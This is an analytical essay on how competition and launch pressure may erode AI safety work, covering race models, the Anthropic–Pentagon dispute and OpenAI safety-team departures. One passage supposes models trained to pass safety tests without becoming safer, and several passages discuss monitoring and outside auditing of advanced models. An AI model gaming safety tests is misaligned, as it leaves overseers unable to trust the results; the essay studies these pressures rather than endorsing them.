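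The surveillance limit rests more on values than on technical knowledge, so the democratic objection to it is stronger. But the gap in the law is also clearer for surveillance. American agencies can buy location and browsing data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI can combine such data into detailed profiles of millions of people. Congress, which is as much a part of the elected government as the president, never specifically approved that use of AI. "Any lawful use" would still allow it because Congress has not prohibited it.

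The government also agreed to Anthropic's limits for as long as it accepted the contracts. The Pentagon was entitled to change its mind, and neither side disputed that it could stop buying Claude. Refusing to renew the contracts would have settled who decides on military use. Most of the litigation is about the penalties the government added.

### What the rivals signed

Fortune reported that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. The deal allowed all lawful uses, but OpenAI named mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons among its red lines. The published clause on weapons applied only where law, regulation or department policy already required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added wording in early March against intentional surveillance of Americans. It also said its own safeguards and staff would help enforce the limits.

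xAI had reportedly accepted all lawful uses on classified systems a few days before the ban. Press reports in April described a deal in which Google discouraged both disputed uses but got no veto over lawful operations. Neither Google nor xAI published its full contract. Anthropic was not among the eight companies whose agreements for classified networks the Pentagon announced in May.

These deals would show competition eroding a safety limit if fear of losing the business led a company to give up a limit it wanted to keep. Hegseth used competition as leverage when he told Amodei about the other vendors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the autumn talks, which may be better evidence of erosion than OpenAI's deal. But this too could have an innocent explanation, since terms written for the public can be a poor fit for government experts, as the trouble at the health agency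 suggests.

OpenAI's position seems to mix commercial interest with a real difference of view. It dropped its general ban on military use two years before this dispute. It said its limits were nearly the same as Anthropic's but was willing to tie them to existing law and its own safeguards. Amodei reportedly called these safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that the news site The Information published. Each company had a commercial reason to describe its own approach as the responsible one.

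There is no sign that xAI ever wanted such limits. Competition can remove a limit even if no company changes its mind, because a buyer can choose the seller with the fewest conditions. The result is the same for the people the limit was meant to protect, but it would be wrong to count this as a developer abandoning its principles under pressure.

The dispute provides little evidence about crowding out, since the two sides argued about permitted uses, not time for testing. It is also hard to generalise from, because few customers can threaten a supplier with a national security designation. The drafts that OpenAI and the Pentagon exchanged before 27 February would be more informative. If OpenAI asked for firmer limits while Anthropic was still in the running and dropped them to close the deal, competition probably weakened the limits. If OpenAI's first draft already allowed all lawful uses,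 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed from the start.

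## Models of developers racing to be first

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a single case, but economists and AI researchers have used game theory to study how competition affects safety more generally. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers specify what each developer wants and can do, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be dangerous even if every developer is rational and none wants a disaster.

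### Capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that much later work extends. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of precaution s from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

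A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to each of the others, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, teams don't mind who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

The range of capabilities, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score. That would rarely change the winner if capabilities ranged from 0 to 20, but often would if they ranged from 0 to 1.

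Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because teams knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Every team is then in the same position, and in the symmetric equilibrium they all choose the same s. To find it, imagine that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s on average and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win gains the team se. The benefit of the cut is εse/μ.
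- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The cost of the cut is ε/n.

Teams stop cutting when the benefit equals the cost, which means that se/μ = 1/n, or

s = μ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, teams take full precautions.

More teams mean less safety because a team suffers from its own carelessness only when it wins, and a team with four equal rivals wins a fifth of the time. With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 0.5. Five teams choose s = 0.2, and the risk is 0.8. If e falls to 0.5, the five teams choose s = 0.4 and the risk falls to 0.6. Two teams with that level of enmity would take full precautions.

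### What teams know about each other

Now suppose every team knows every team's capability, and let Δ be the capability gap between the best team and the second best. The second team can win only if its safety is more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader chooses s, winning is worth at most s − Δ to the second team, while losing is worth s(1 − e). The second team has no reason to overtake if s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or full precautions if Δ is larger than e.

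A leader that is far ahead can be careful without losing the race, but it takes almost no precautions when a rival is close. The average gap with n teams is μ/(n + 1), so close races become more common as teams join.

There is also an intermediate case in which each team knows only its own capability. Teams that know they are weak take more risks. (People in a laboratory race game also took more risks when they were behind, as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports.) The formulas for the three cases give these disaster risks:

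| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Range (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. The bottom row shows that knowing rivals' capabilities as well as one's own can raise the risk further. When teams know only their own capability, a careless winner must be a weak team, and a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too. If teams know every capability, one close rival is enough to make even a strong leader careless. As the range of capabilities grows, the chance that every team is weak falls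 much faster than the chance that the top two are close.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that this result depends on small leads deciding the race. In its model, two states compete for a dangerous military technology. A higher score makes a state more likely to win but does not guarantee victory, and a parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead helps. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the 2013 model. In one example with high enmity, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only if m is above about 6. At m = 6, a state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 65 per cent of the time.

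Below that point, public knowledge reduces the risk, because states that discover a wide gap between them compete less. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds something similar for states that trail in a race. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, that state uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the risk, as they would if both states tested the technology. Safety then falls further, because each state's precautions slow only that state, while its rival gets part of the benefit. One of their historical examples is the missile race of the 1950s, when the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production and the United States, believing itself behind, built missiles faster instead of backing down. The example fits the model but doesn't test it, because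 they chose it to illustrate the mechanism.

### A fixed budget for speed and safety

In the 2013 model, a team chooses only its level of safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) give each firm a limited stock of resources to divide between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Putting more resources into speed improves a firm's chance of getting there first, while putting more into safety lowers the probability of a catastrophe ("doom" in the model) but delays the firm's arrival.

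If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, and the risk of doom rises. A monopolist hurries only to get the benefits sooner. A firm with rivals can also take the prize from them by speeding up, and its safety spending helps it keep the prize only if it wins.

When the number of firms exceeds a certain threshold, they keep racing even though the arrival of AGI has a negative expected value for each of them. In an invented example, AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it safely, doom is a loss of 50 for every firm, and the risk of doom is 40 per cent. With two equal firms, the expected value for each is 0.6 × 100/2 − 0.4 × 50 = 10. With six, it is 0.6 × 100/6 − 0.4 × 50 = −10, so all six would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if one firm quits and the rest carry on as before, it still faces the expected loss of 20 from doom and gives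 up its expected gain of 10, so it stays in the race. Dziuda likewise told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that firms race "because other firms are racing".

The size of the catastrophe doesn't matter in this comparison, because the firm bears the loss whether it races or quits. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches that conclusion for a race in which catastrophe hits everyone, with players racing "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". The argument depends on the assumption that one firm's exit would not change the risk. Suppose instead that quitting would lower the risk from 40 to 38 per cent but mean giving up a gain of 10. If the firm would lose 50 in a catastrophe, quitting reduces its expected loss by only 1, so it should race. If it would lose 5,000, quitting reduces its expected loss by 100, so it should quit.

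Giving firms more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the risk of doom depends on the number of firms. When there are few, extra resources can make AGI safer, because firms that expect to gain from AGI put some of them into safety to protect that gain. When there are so many firms that the expected value of AGI is negative, extra resources raise the risk, probably because a firm that expects AGI to harm it whoever builds it can improve its position mainly by winning the race. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in an industry with many firms but increase it in one with few.

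### When firms can respond to each other

In the 2013 model each developer chooses once, but real companies watch their rivals and change their plans. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two firms that can change their speed at any moment. The paper followed calls from several AI executives for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up.

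Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. The safety threshold is the highest capability that safety research can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed g below 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, each period carries a chance, called the disaster hazard, of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

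A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. If two firms race side by side, their profits therefore grow at rate α − β. If both match the threshold's speed, g, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no danger.

With a discount rate r, a stream of profit that grows at rate x and faces a constant hazard λ is worth 1/(r − x + λ) times today's profit. Two firms that start level at the threshold can therefore compare

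- joint racing, worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)
- joint pacing, worth 1/(r − g(α − β)).

Pacing is worth more than racing if the hazard λ exceeds (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard grows as capability moves further from the threshold, the same formula holds with λ replaced by the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount.

For example, if g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.04, the cutoff is 0.5 × 0.04, or 2 per cent per period. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, joint pacing is worth 12.5 times current profit. Joint racing is worth 14.3 times at a hazard of 1 per cent and 11.1 times at a hazard of 3 per cent.

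Firms can keep racing even when both would earn more if both slowed down. When both slow down, each loses (1 − g)α in growth from its own capability but regains (1 − g)β because its rival has slowed too. A firm that slows down alone loses the same growth and regains nothing. If the firms are level, it doesn't become safer either, because the danger to both now depends on its rival's model. Slowing down against a rival that always races benefits a firm only if it is ahead and the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α. With α = 0.10, β = 0.06 and g = 0.5, this upper cutoff is 5 per cent.

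| Effective hazard per period | Equilibrium in the example |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Racing only |
| 2% to 5% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 5% | Pacing only |

In the middle range, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, compares this to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Each prefers the stag but will hunt it only if the other does. In the post's simpler model, if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a mutual pause becomes an equilibrium once the risk of disaster reaches 10 per cent. The main difficulty is then assuring each side that the other has really paused.

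A hazard low enough for "racing only" can still add up to a serious danger. At 1 per cent per period, the chance of disaster over 50 periods of racing is 39 per cent. The firms accept this risk because their profits grow in the meantime, but other people bear it without receiving the profits. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own losses, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about harm to society.

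Even when pacing is an equilibrium, firms may not pace from every starting point. If capability is already above the threshold, pacing means pausing until safety research catches up, which sacrifices growth while the existing danger remains. With a hazard of 3 per cent and the other numbers as before, two evenly matched firms will wait at most about 2.6 periods, and will keep racing if safety research needs longer than that. An agreement to slow down may therefore be easier to reach early.

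Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, both cutoffs halve, to 1 and 2.5 per cent, because firms that keep to the threshold give up less growth.

### Hidden progress

Companies use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may not notice immediately that a company has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a delay L between developing a capability and deploying it, and assume that rivals see only deployed models. A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can then speed up without being seen for L periods and build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds.

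The longest delay at which pacing can last depends on the hazard. In the example, pacing can last with a delay of up to 4.8 periods when the hazard is 3 per cent. At 2.2 per cent, just above the lower cutoff, the limit is only about 0.85 periods, or roughly ten months if a period is a year. Pacing cannot last with any delay when the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and it is an equilibrium regardless of the delay when the hazard is above the upper cutoff.

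Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a benefit in showing internal progress to others before release, for example through an outside evaluator such as METR placed inside the company. In the 2013 model, knowing rivals' capabilities can be dangerous because teams choose only once and can use that knowledge only to see when cutting corners would benefit them. Firms in the 2026 model choose repeatedly, so they can also respond to a rival that speeds up, and the prospect of that response discourages rivals from doing so. AI companies release models repeatedly, so the 2026 model fits them better, unless they expect one lead to decide the race permanently.

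### The prize, the price of safety and the shared disaster

All these models reward a developer for being ahead, and most of them make the reward large. In the 2013 model, enmity (e) represents what a team loses when a rival wins. Five teams with μ = 1 take full precautions if e is 0.2 or less, so the danger disappears if coming second is nearly as good as winning. The Pentagon's agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks offer some support for this possibility. But the prize in the models is usually a future system much more powerful than today's, and nobody knows whether one company could keep it to itself. A developer that wrongly expects the winner to take everything will also race just as hard as one that is right. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Vladimir Putin has said whoever leads in AI will rule the world.

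The models also assume that safety work slows developers down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the usual reason, that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. The assumption is plausible for tests that must finish before a launch, but less convincing for work that also improves the product, such as training a model to follow instructions reliably. A company under pressure might cut the tests and increase the training, which a race model with a single number for safety can't represent.

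Finally, the 2013 model assumes that a disaster hits everyone. Suppose instead that it ruins only the team that causes it and leaves each of the others with 1 − e. Losing to a careless rival is then less bad, so teams have less reason to race. The equilibrium becomes s = 1 − e + μ/n. For five teams with e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk falls from 0.6 to 0.3. With e = 1, it stays at 0.8, because teams that hate losing that much gain nothing from surviving a rival's disaster.

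The risk of a shared disaster can also make cooperation easier. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms slow down only because a disaster would end their own profits as well as their rival's.

### If customers reward safety

Some customers will pay more for a safe product, which offsets part of the developer's cost of precautions. Suppose this extra demand restores half of the score a team loses by taking precautions in the 2013 model. Each cut in safety then helps a team half as much, so equilibrium safety doubles. For five teams with e = 1 and μ = 1, the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.6. If demand restores four fifths of the lost score, these teams take full precautions.

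*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models such customers in more detail. In the paper, one developer sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it in a chatbot. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the developer and the agencies can pay for additional safety training.

Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others. The developer also benefits, since it can charge more for access to a safer model. But it has to bargain with each agency over the fee and gets only part of the value its safety work creates, so it may still invest too little. In this economic model, a legal minimum for safety raises investment in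 it, although a very strict minimum could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, so the result only partly counters the racing models. A travel agency loses money when its chatbot gives bad advice. If the model behind that chatbot helps someone make a biological weapon, the agency suffers no more than anyone else, so it has little reason to pay to prevent it. Market rewards could therefore improve the kinds of safety that customers notice while the race still pushes developers to neglect catastrophic risks.

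Customers can also reward speed. The Pentagon aims to deploy new models within 30 days of release, which gives a developer that releases a model first a chance to win military business while its rivals are still testing.

### From possible to large

The formulas show that competition can make rational developers cut safety, but they can't be used to estimate how much safety work real companies have cut, because nobody has measured enmity, decisiveness or the hazard. The 2013 model predicts near-certain disaster for some values of these quantities and no disaster for others.

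Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies plausible numbers to a model of three labs that divide their computing power among capabilities research, safety research and serving customers. The main inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, labs going at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field, and the risk of catastrophe along the way is 75 per cent.

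| Arrangement | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| One rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The rule in the bottom row maximises the labs' joint payoff and almost completely halts capability research. If one lab slowed that much alone, the other two would cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk would fall to 57 per cent. UChicago Harris summarises the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors more optimistically, saying that if one firm can credibly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, whether rivals slow down or speed up after a small act of restraint depends on the size of the prize for winning.

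Extra safety work also reduces risk less than one might expect, because it makes speed less dangerous and therefore more attractive. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs increase capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, and the risk falls only to about 54 per cent. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race.

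The figures are less accurate than their precision suggests. Gan assumed, rather than observed, that racing labs choose a 50 per cent research share, then adjusted the value of a head start until the model produced that share. No value produces it if the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. If the starting risk is 25 per cent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Gan calls the numbers illustrative, not estimates of any lab's capabilities or of the risk of catastrophe.

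Researchers could measure some of the missing quantities. Sales data might show how many customers a company loses for each month it delays a model, and internal schedules would show how much of a delay comes from safety tests. Researchers would also need to know who at the company decides to shorten a test, because models of the race treat each developer as a single person with a single aim.

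## How release dates reduce safety work inside a company

Managers at an AI company decide what to reward, but they see only part of what their employees do. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) looks at agents with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. One of its examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. AI developers may have a similar problem, because a late launch is much easier to notice than a hazard that nobody had time to look for.

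### One employee, two tasks

Suppose an employee puts effort x into release and effort y into safety. Each unit of release effort earns a reward b and each unit of safety effort earns d, counting promotion and a manager's approval as well as money. The effort costs the employee

(x² + y²)/2 + kxy

Here k is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how much harder work on one task makes the other. It is positive when, for example, both tasks need the same hours, and negative when work on one makes the other easier.

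The employee chooses x and y to make bx + dy minus this cost as large as possible. At the best choice, a little more effort on either task costs exactly what it earns, so b = x + ky and d = y + kx. Solving these two equations for safety effort gives

y = (d − kb)/(1 − k²)

The table keeps the safety reward at d = 0.8 and raises the release reward from 1 to 1.4.

| k | Release reward (b) | Release effort (x) | Safety effort (y) |
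|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.33 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 1.4 | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.87 | 1.73 |
| −0.5 | 1.4 | 2.40 | 2.00 |

With k = 0.5, safety effort falls by two thirds even though the company's reward for safety is unchanged. Safety effort would reach zero if the release reward, b, rose to 1.6. With k = −0.5, the same increase in the release reward raises safety effort. Release pressure therefore reduces safety work only where the two tasks compete.

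Holmstrom and Milgrom's own model also includes the risk that employees bear when their pay depends partly on luck. For most of their results, they assume that the burden of work on an employee depends only on total effort, so a higher reward for one task always draws attention away from the others. Anyone who applies those results to AI companies is therefore assuming crowding out from the start, and nobody has measured k at an AI developer.

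The net cost of safety work to a company probably depends on the kind of work. Training that also improves the product may bring in more than it costs. Tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon probably have a net cost, because they take up specialists and computers shortly before a launch and attract few customers. If so, release pressure would reduce those tests.

A company that wants to prevent this can reward safety more. To keep safety effort at 0.40 when b rises to 1.4, it has to raise d from 0.8 to 1.0. But it can reward only what it can measure, and employees will work towards the measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve her rating. Similarly, if a developer paid staff when their models passed safety tests, the staff might train the models to pass the tests without making them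 safer.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two other remedies. The company can weaken the reward for the task that is easy to measure, for instance by paying a fixed wage with no bonus for launching on time. It can also give the two tasks to different people. An employee with no release duties would choose y = d = 0.8 regardless of the release reward.

### Computing power promised to safety

OpenAI tried something like that separation in July 2023, when it set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

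A separate safety team gives its members time for safety work, but they still have to compete with other teams for computers. According to press reports in May 2024, based on about half a dozen unnamed people, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors, and the team never used close to the 20 per cent of computing power it had been promised. Outsiders can't check this without figures from the company. The promise was also vague, since it could mean a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing power every year or a twentieth of it every year for four years. OpenAI's computing power was growing so fast that even the full amount promised would soon have been a small share of the total.

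OpenAI dissolved the team the same month and said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research. In the two-task model, this puts release and safety work back into the same jobs, which is harmful if k is positive. The company's reasoning makes sense if k is negative, because researchers who build a model may be well placed to make it safe.

### Launch dates and the burden of proof

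A launch date puts the most pressure on safety tests when the company announces it before the tests end. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* describes how OpenAI reportedly sent out invitations to the launch party for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, before the safety team ran its tests. "We basically failed at the process," an unnamed source said. OpenAI told The Washington Post at the time that it had not cut corners, but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It later said that it needed less time for tests because it had automated some of them.

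Planning a launch party early makes a release harder to delay. Once customers and journalists expect a model on a certain day, managers have to explain a postponement in public, whereas they can shorten a test without anyone outside the company noticing. Early planning doesn't prove that anyone shortened a test, because a company can cancel a party.

The harm a fixed release date does also depends on whether testers must find a danger to stop the launch or the company must complete a set amount of testing before it. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and each day of testing has a 10 per cent chance of finding it. Twenty days of tests miss the flaw with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, and five days miss it with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. If the company launches unless testers have found a danger, cutting the tests from twenty days to five makes the launch of a dangerous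 model almost five times as likely. If the company launches only after twenty days of tests without a finding, starting the tests late delays the launch instead.

In 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of risk in its safety framework. Testers did not have to show that Astra had reached that level before the company slowed the release.

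Such a rule works only if managers can't get around it. The best evidence on that point comes from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

### Sworn testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. The trial took place in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk owns a rival developer, xAI, and Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* notes that he stood to gain if the suit held back a competitor.

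Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a recorded deposition that Sam Altman had told her a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviews models before release. She said he had attributed the decision to the legal department (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). When asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*).

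Murati knew first-hand what Altman had told her, and she risked prosecution if she lied. She knew less directly what the lawyers had decided, and she now runs a competing company. The reported testimony doesn't give Altman's motive or establish that the model was released without a review. It therefore shows a weakness in the board's authority more clearly than an effect of release dates, since a review board can't stop a launch if a senior executive can persuade colleagues that the review isn't needed.

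Rosie Campbell joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on its AGI Readiness team, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for much more capable AI. She left in 2024 after OpenAI dissolved the team. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* quotes her as saying that OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she joined and became "more like a product-focused organization". According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), the company offered members of the dissolved safety teams the chance to find other jobs there, so dissolving a team did not necessarily reduce the number of safety researchers.

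Under cross-examination, Campbell accepted that OpenAI had probably needed significant funding. Altman's own defence was similar. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports his argument that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop AI that was both safe and powerful. In the two-task model, he was claiming that release and safety help each other, because revenue from products pays for safety research.

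Altman could be right about the long term and his critics about the short term. In the weeks before a launch, the company has a fixed number of testers and processors, so using them for the launch leaves fewer for safety work. Over several years, revenue can pay for more testers and processors, if the company spends enough of it on safety. The company has reportedly refused safety researchers computing power, which suggests that it won't do so automatically.

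A jury rejected Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's change from its original nonprofit purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle whether launches had reduced safety work.

### Resignations in 2024

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported his accusation that the company had neglected "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Leike is the strongest public witness on resources because he was responsible for the team that needed them, though he was less well placed to judge whether other teams had a better use for that computing power.

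Altman replied that Leike was right that "we have a lot more to do" and promised to do it. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then said in a joint statement that nobody had a proven playbook for developing such advanced AI, according to a repost titled *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*. In the widely known parts of these replies, they did not dispute that the team had run short of computing power. Soon afterwards OpenAI set up a board committee on safety and gave it 90 days to review the company's processes. Because Altman, the chief executive, was a member, the committee was not a strong check on his launch dates.

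Other people who left that year complained mainly about what they could publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) in August about a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of advanced AI, and about the growing influence of communications and lobbying staff. He said he could not speak for everyone who had resigned. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, also cited limits on publishing when he left in October. Fortune (2024) reported that he criticized AI companies in general for not necessarily giving safety enough attention "by default". He had shown Altman a draft. These complaints concern whether outsiders learn about risks, but a company could restrict publication without shortening any test.

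### Departures in 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports his view that both companies cared more about beating competitors than about safety. Coxon had spent three years at the two companies researching pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). His job let him see and compare how hard the two companies were pushing to make their models more capable, but it gave him a less direct view of safety testing.

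Joe Benton, a safety researcher, said he left Anthropic because AI development was moving faster than efforts on safety and transparency (Lawson, 2026, *Former Anthropic Safety Researcher Warns AI Race Could Become ‘Uncontrollable’*). Capabilities could outpace safety work even while safety work was growing, so he wasn't necessarily saying that other work was crowding it out.

According to Fortune, Anthropic had recently announced steps to put safety ahead of speed whenever the two are "in tension".

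OpenAI lost several senior people in 2026. Axios names Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, who had led mission alignment; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who stayed less than a year. Axios doesn't give reasons for their departures, and people also leave for better jobs or a rest, so the departures are weak evidence of why safety work changed. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused some of its work. If he is right, the threat of resignations gives managers a reason to protect safety work, since experienced researchers are hard to replace.

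A former xAI engineer has sued the company, claiming it fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's June 2026 report, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*. This is one side's allegation, but the case could make internal messages public.

### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff around the start of October 2026. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach in July. OpenAI had asked the evaluator METR to audit the incident independently. The accounts below come from Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) and ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

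| Person | Work at OpenAI | Account of the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR | OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. |
| Jasmine Wang | Program manager on the safety team | OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company gave her that access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. |
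| Mikita Balesni | Commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring | He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety before its near-term interests. Their letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. |

OpenAI said that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and it denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It has not published details. The three researchers also deny leaking concerns about the monitoring of Astra to the news site The Information.

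Both sides' accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a rule on confidential information while trying to help an auditor, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who annoy it. The messages to METR and the written rules would help settle the matter. OpenAI had already fired two researchers over alleged leaks in 2024, before the Hugging Face investigation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*.

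Neither side says that the three had delayed a launch. The dismissals matter for crowding out mainly because they affect the staff who remain. If employees believe that working closely with an outside evaluator could get them fired, the reward for safety work (d in the model) falls, even if OpenAI had good reasons for all three dismissals. The former employees write that colleagues are now afraid to speak up. They also worry that OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify giving auditors less access.

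### Why leavers are an unusual sample

People who leave a company can criticise it more freely than people who stay, and those who resign in protest are the most likely to explain why in public. In a hypothetical company with 100 safety staff, 20 think that launches cut into their work. If half of these 20 leave and speak out, and one in 40 of the other staff does the same, 10 of the 12 public statements will be critical, or 83 per cent. If 60 of the 100 held that view and people left and spoke out at the same rates, 30 of 31 statements would be critical, or 97 per cent. An outsider who hears mostly criticism therefore can't tell whether it comes from a small minority or from most of the staff.

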